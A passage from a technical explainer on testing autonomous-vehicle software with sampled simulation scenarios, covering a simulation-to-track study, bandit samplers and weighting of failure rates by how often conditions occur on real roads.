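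Still, a faster start is plausible here, because the score depends mainly on two of the ten settings, the sun's height and the fog. The most influential settings should have the smallest bases. If the sequence follows the order in which Ferree lists the settings, fog density has base 3, but the sun's height has base 29, the largest of the ten.

### From 1,294 simulations to 23 runs on a track

A simulated failure is useful only if the real car would fail too. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked whether failures in simulation also happened on a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software from 2019. They built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and simulated the car there before driving it on the real roads.

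In one scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway, and walks on. Three quantities vary: the pedestrian starts 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walks 4 to 7 metres before stopping, and hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds. The safety property requires more than 2.5 metres between the centres of the car and the pedestrian at every moment, so the score is the smallest distance minus 2.5 metres.

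VerifAI sampled the scenario, which was written in Scenic, at random with every value in each range equally likely, not with a low-discrepancy sequence. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% broke the property. Most failures formed one cluster at short start delays and short walking distances. A few more occurred at long delays, which the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce.

Fremont and colleagues picked seven cases from the plots. The failing cases came from the main cluster. The marginal cases passed in simulation but were close to failures, so a small error on the track might make them fail. The safe cases had only passing tests around them.

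| Group | Cases | Smallest distance in simulation | Track runs | Runs that broke the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | 2 | 1.91 m and 2.23 m | 8 | 5 |
| Marginal | 3 | 4.05 m to 5.85 m | 10 | 1 |
| Safe | 2 | 5.45 m and 5.95 m | 5 | 0 |

Of the runs that had failed in simulation, 62.5% also failed on the track, and 93.3% of those that had passed also passed. These percentages are rough because there were so few runs. The usual 95% confidence interval for five out of eight is about 24% to 91%. The simulation was still clearly informative. If its results were unrelated to those on the track, a split at least this lopsided would occur slightly less than 1% of the time, assuming the runs were independent.

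The marginal group also shows why a map is more useful than a list of scores. The marginal case that failed on the track had a smallest distance of 5.85 metres in simulation, more than the 5.45 metres of one of the safe cases. It looked safe by its own score, and only the results of nearby tests gave a reason to doubt it. One failure in ten runs is little evidence, but choosing cases by their neighbours requires tests on all sides of each candidate, which an evenly spaced sample helps to provide.

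The pedestrian was a dummy on a moving platform. In one run of a failing case, the car braked, crept forward several times while the dummy stood still, and finally hit it. Not all of the other violations were close calls. The car's bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre and its side only 0.95 metres, so a pedestrian 2.4 metres from the centre is 0.3 metres from the car if in front of it, but nearly 1.5 metres away if beside it.

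Fremont and colleagues traced four of the six unsafe runs to planning, where the software switched back and forth between yielding and overtaking. In another, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Only the collision came from a perception failure, in which the car did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Testing the perception network alone would have missed most of these problems.

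The same case could turn out very differently from run to run. In one marginal case, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. The platform could not start automatically after a set delay, so a person watched a countdown and started it by hand, which caused part of the variation.

To separate such errors from flaws in the simulator, the team simulated four runs five more times each, using the values that had occurred on the track. They compared the paths with the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst deviation between two timed paths and counts one metre of distance as equal to one second of time. The real path differed from the simulated ones by 5 to 11 on average, and the simulated ones differed from one another by 1 to 4. None of the seven cases had a simulated score above 3.45, so none had enough margin to guarantee that the simulated result would hold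 for the real car.

Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day for about 25 runs. At that rate, running 1,000 low-discrepancy points on a track is impractical, so even coverage has to come from the simulation.

### Halton, cross-entropy and bandit samplers

After using a little computation to map roughly where failures occur, a tester may want to find more of them in the scenarios that matter. Viswanadha and colleagues compared three samplers for this purpose on seven scenarios from a US government list of typical pre-crash situations, such as an oncoming car turning left across the road or a pedestrian stepping out. Each sampler had 30 minutes per scenario in the CARLA simulator, and the safety property required the centres of the vehicles to stay at least 5 metres apart.

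Cross-entropy sampling concentrates on buckets of values that have produced failures, and it can get stuck there. The bandit sampler takes its name from a gambler who faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and has to divide the coins between machines that have paid out and machines that are still largely untried. Each bucket plays the part of a machine, and a failure counts as a payout. Before each test, the sampler computes for every bucket $j$

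$$Q_j = \hat{\mu}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{T_j}},$$

where $\hat{\mu}_j$ is the share of tests in the bucket that failed, $T_j$ is the number of tests there so far, and $t$ is the total number of tests. It picks the bucket with the highest value and draws a random point inside it.

Suppose brightness has only two buckets. After 50 tests, the sampler has tried the dark bucket 45 times and found 18 failures, and the bright one five times and found none. The value for the dark bucket is 0.40 + 0.42 = 0.82, and for the bright one it is 0 + 1.25, so the next test is bright. If the bright tests keep passing, the bright bucket's value falls below the dark bucket's after seven more, and the sampler returns to the dark bucket. Nothing in cross-entropy sampling would have favored those seven tests. Like cross-entropy, the bandit sampler handles each quantity separately, so it has the same weakness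 with combinations of quantities.

The bandit sampler found more failures than Halton and slightly fewer than cross-entropy, but its failures were more varied than cross-entropy's. Viswanadha and colleagues judged this variety by eye from a plot, without measuring it, so it's hard to tell how much of the space the bandit and cross-entropy samplers left unexplored. They also calculate confidence intervals for Halton's failure rate as if its points were independent random draws, which they are not.

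The bandit sampler can also handle several safety properties at once, ranked by importance. In one test, five other cars drove towards an intersection, and the car under test had to stay at least 5 metres from each. The sampler records which properties each failure breaks, keeps only the worst combinations found so far, and gives buckets credit only for those. Once a test has broken three of the properties in the given order, buckets that led only to the first two lose their credit.

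When the five properties were ranked by importance and five simulations ran in parallel, the bandit sampler found scenarios that broke all five. Without the ranking, it found scenarios that broke at most four. Cross-entropy sampling found no failures. It counted a test as a failure only if all five properties broke together, so it had no partial successes to learn from. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) uses the same bandit sampler to test networks that predict what other drivers will do.

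### Choosing a few scenarios from many

A tester who needs to shorten a long list of scenarios can choose the subset with the lowest discrepancy. Suppose the list has nine scenarios that differ only in the speed of the car ahead, at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 of its range, and there is time for three. Among the 84 possible choices, the speeds 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have the lowest star discrepancy, 0.2. For 20 scenarios out of 1,000 there are about $3 \times 10^{41}$ choices, so a tester has to rely on a search that improves the subset step by step.

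*Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work that minimises discrepancy when only a limited number of driving scenarios can be run. The paper's own method aims for small gaps instead. It assumes that a test result also holds for nearby scenarios, and represents that neighbourhood as a sphere around each test point. New spheres move apart, as if they repelled each other, until they overlap as little as possible. After each round, the method uses the failures found so far to decide where to place the next batch, and it stops when the spheres cover a chosen share of the space. Ge and colleagues report that it evaluates vehicles faster and more accurately and finds more critical scenarios.

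The radius of the spheres is an assumption, and it largely determines the number of tests. With a radius of 0.1 in a cube with sides of 1, filling the volume takes at least 239 spheres in three dimensions. In ten dimensions, one for each setting in the CARLA thesis, the minimum is almost four billion.

*ScenicRules*, a 2026 benchmark, also aims to keep gaps small, but it chooses scenarios from a finite list. An automatic generator combines traffic manoeuvres, such as going straight or turning left, with positions of other vehicles, such as ahead or in a faster lane. The benchmark encodes each combination as a row of attributes, and a greedy rule repeatedly adds the scenario farthest from those already chosen. This is meant to keep the largest distance from any unchosen scenario to its nearest chosen one small, which is a version of dispersion for a finite list.

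In the example with nine speeds, the rule might start at 0.5, then add 0.1 and 0.9. Some speeds are then 0.2 away from the nearest test, whereas tests at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would leave every speed within 0.1. The rule favours extremes, which can help when failures tend to occur at the edges. It cannot select situations that the generator doesn't produce, and the developers added near-accidents from collision reports filed with the California Department of Motor Vehicles.

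The learned sequences of Van Huffel and colleagues could also supply a small set of scenarios, but they did not try them on driving.

Low-discrepancy points can also help to select recordings of real drives. Uhlig and Botes, in *Autonomous vehicle model training and validation using low-discrepancy sequences*, US patent 11971958, describe a procedure for building a training set. Patent Leaderboard, a website that lists patents by inventor, gives its date of issue as 30 April 2024. The procedure has four steps:

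1. Generate a low-discrepancy sequence in a space whose axes describe the surroundings and the state of the vehicle, for example brightness and speed.
2. Match every record in the driving log to a point of the sequence.
3. For each point with at least one matching record, put one of its records into the training set.
4. Train the driving model on that set.

Suppose a log has a million records, 20,000 of them from night, and the sequence has 1,000 points, half of them in the dark half of the space. If every point has a match, the selection contains 500 night records, while a random selection of 1,000 would contain about 20. Points without a match add nothing to the training set, but they show conditions the fleet has never recorded, which a tester could simulate. The patent's abstract gives no results, so it is not evidence that models trained this way drive better.

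### How often each scenario occurs on real roads

The mean score of about 9 in the CARLA thesis is an average over scenarios in which the sun is below the horizon half of the time and every fog density is equally common. About a quarter of the scenarios combine rain in the upper half of its range with a road in the drier half of its range. As Ferree points out, a real vehicle will meet far more clear days than downpours. The mean score therefore does not estimate performance in ordinary driving. The 2% failure rate in the pedestrian study has the same limitation, because the pedestrian is as likely to set off after 7 seconds as after 15.

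To get the rate on the road, a tester has to weight each region of the box by how often it occurs there. If region $k$ makes up a share $q_k$ of real driving and the network fails in a share $p_k$ of the tests in that region, then

$$p_{\text{road}} = \sum_k q_k\, p_k.$$

Suppose half of the box is dark and half is light, and the tester runs 400 tests in each half. The network fails in 60% of the dark tests and 5% of the light ones, so 32.5% of all tests fail. If only a tenth of real driving happens in the dark, the failure rate on the road is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% = 10.5%.

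| Share of driving in the dark | Failure rate on the road |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7.75% |
| 10% | 10.5% |
| 50%, as in the box | 32.5% |
| 90% | 54.5% |

With 400 random tests in each half, sampling error shifts the 10.5% by only about two percentage points either way. An error in the share of dark driving can matter more, and further tests don't reduce it. The weights also can't correct for differences within a region. Suppose half of the dark scenes in the box show lit streets, where the network fails 20% of the time, and half show unlit roads, where it always fails. If nearly all night driving is on lit streets, the failure rate in the dark is about 20% instead of 60%, and the overall rate on the road is about 6.5% instead of 10.5%.

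Test drives on public roads need no such correction, because scenarios occur there at their real frequency. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) treats such drives as scenarios drawn from an "operational scenario distribution", which covers the conditions the vehicle is designed for. The drawback is that they require many miles. Ferree quotes a calculation by Kalra and Paddock that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is at most 1.09 per 100 million miles. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million.

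The weights can come from recordings of human drivers. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses such recordings to calibrate 14 kinds of scenario, and sorts individual cases into five risk levels: trivial, low, medium, high and infeasible. A tester who knows how common each level is can test the risky ones heavily and still compute a rate per encounter on the road. Converting that to a rate per mile also requires the number of encounters per mile. If a car met a hesitating pedestrian once every 10,000 miles, and the 2% rate from the simulations held on the road, it would come too close about twice in a million miles.

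The tester can also match the points to how often each condition occurs on the road. If a tenth of driving is in the dark, values from 0 to 0.1 on the brightness axis of the sequence become dark scenes and the rest become light ones. The points are then spread evenly over driving time, and the unweighted share of failing tests estimates the failure rate on the road. But only 80 of 800 tests are now in the dark, where the network fails most often, so they show where those failures occur in much less detail than 400 would.
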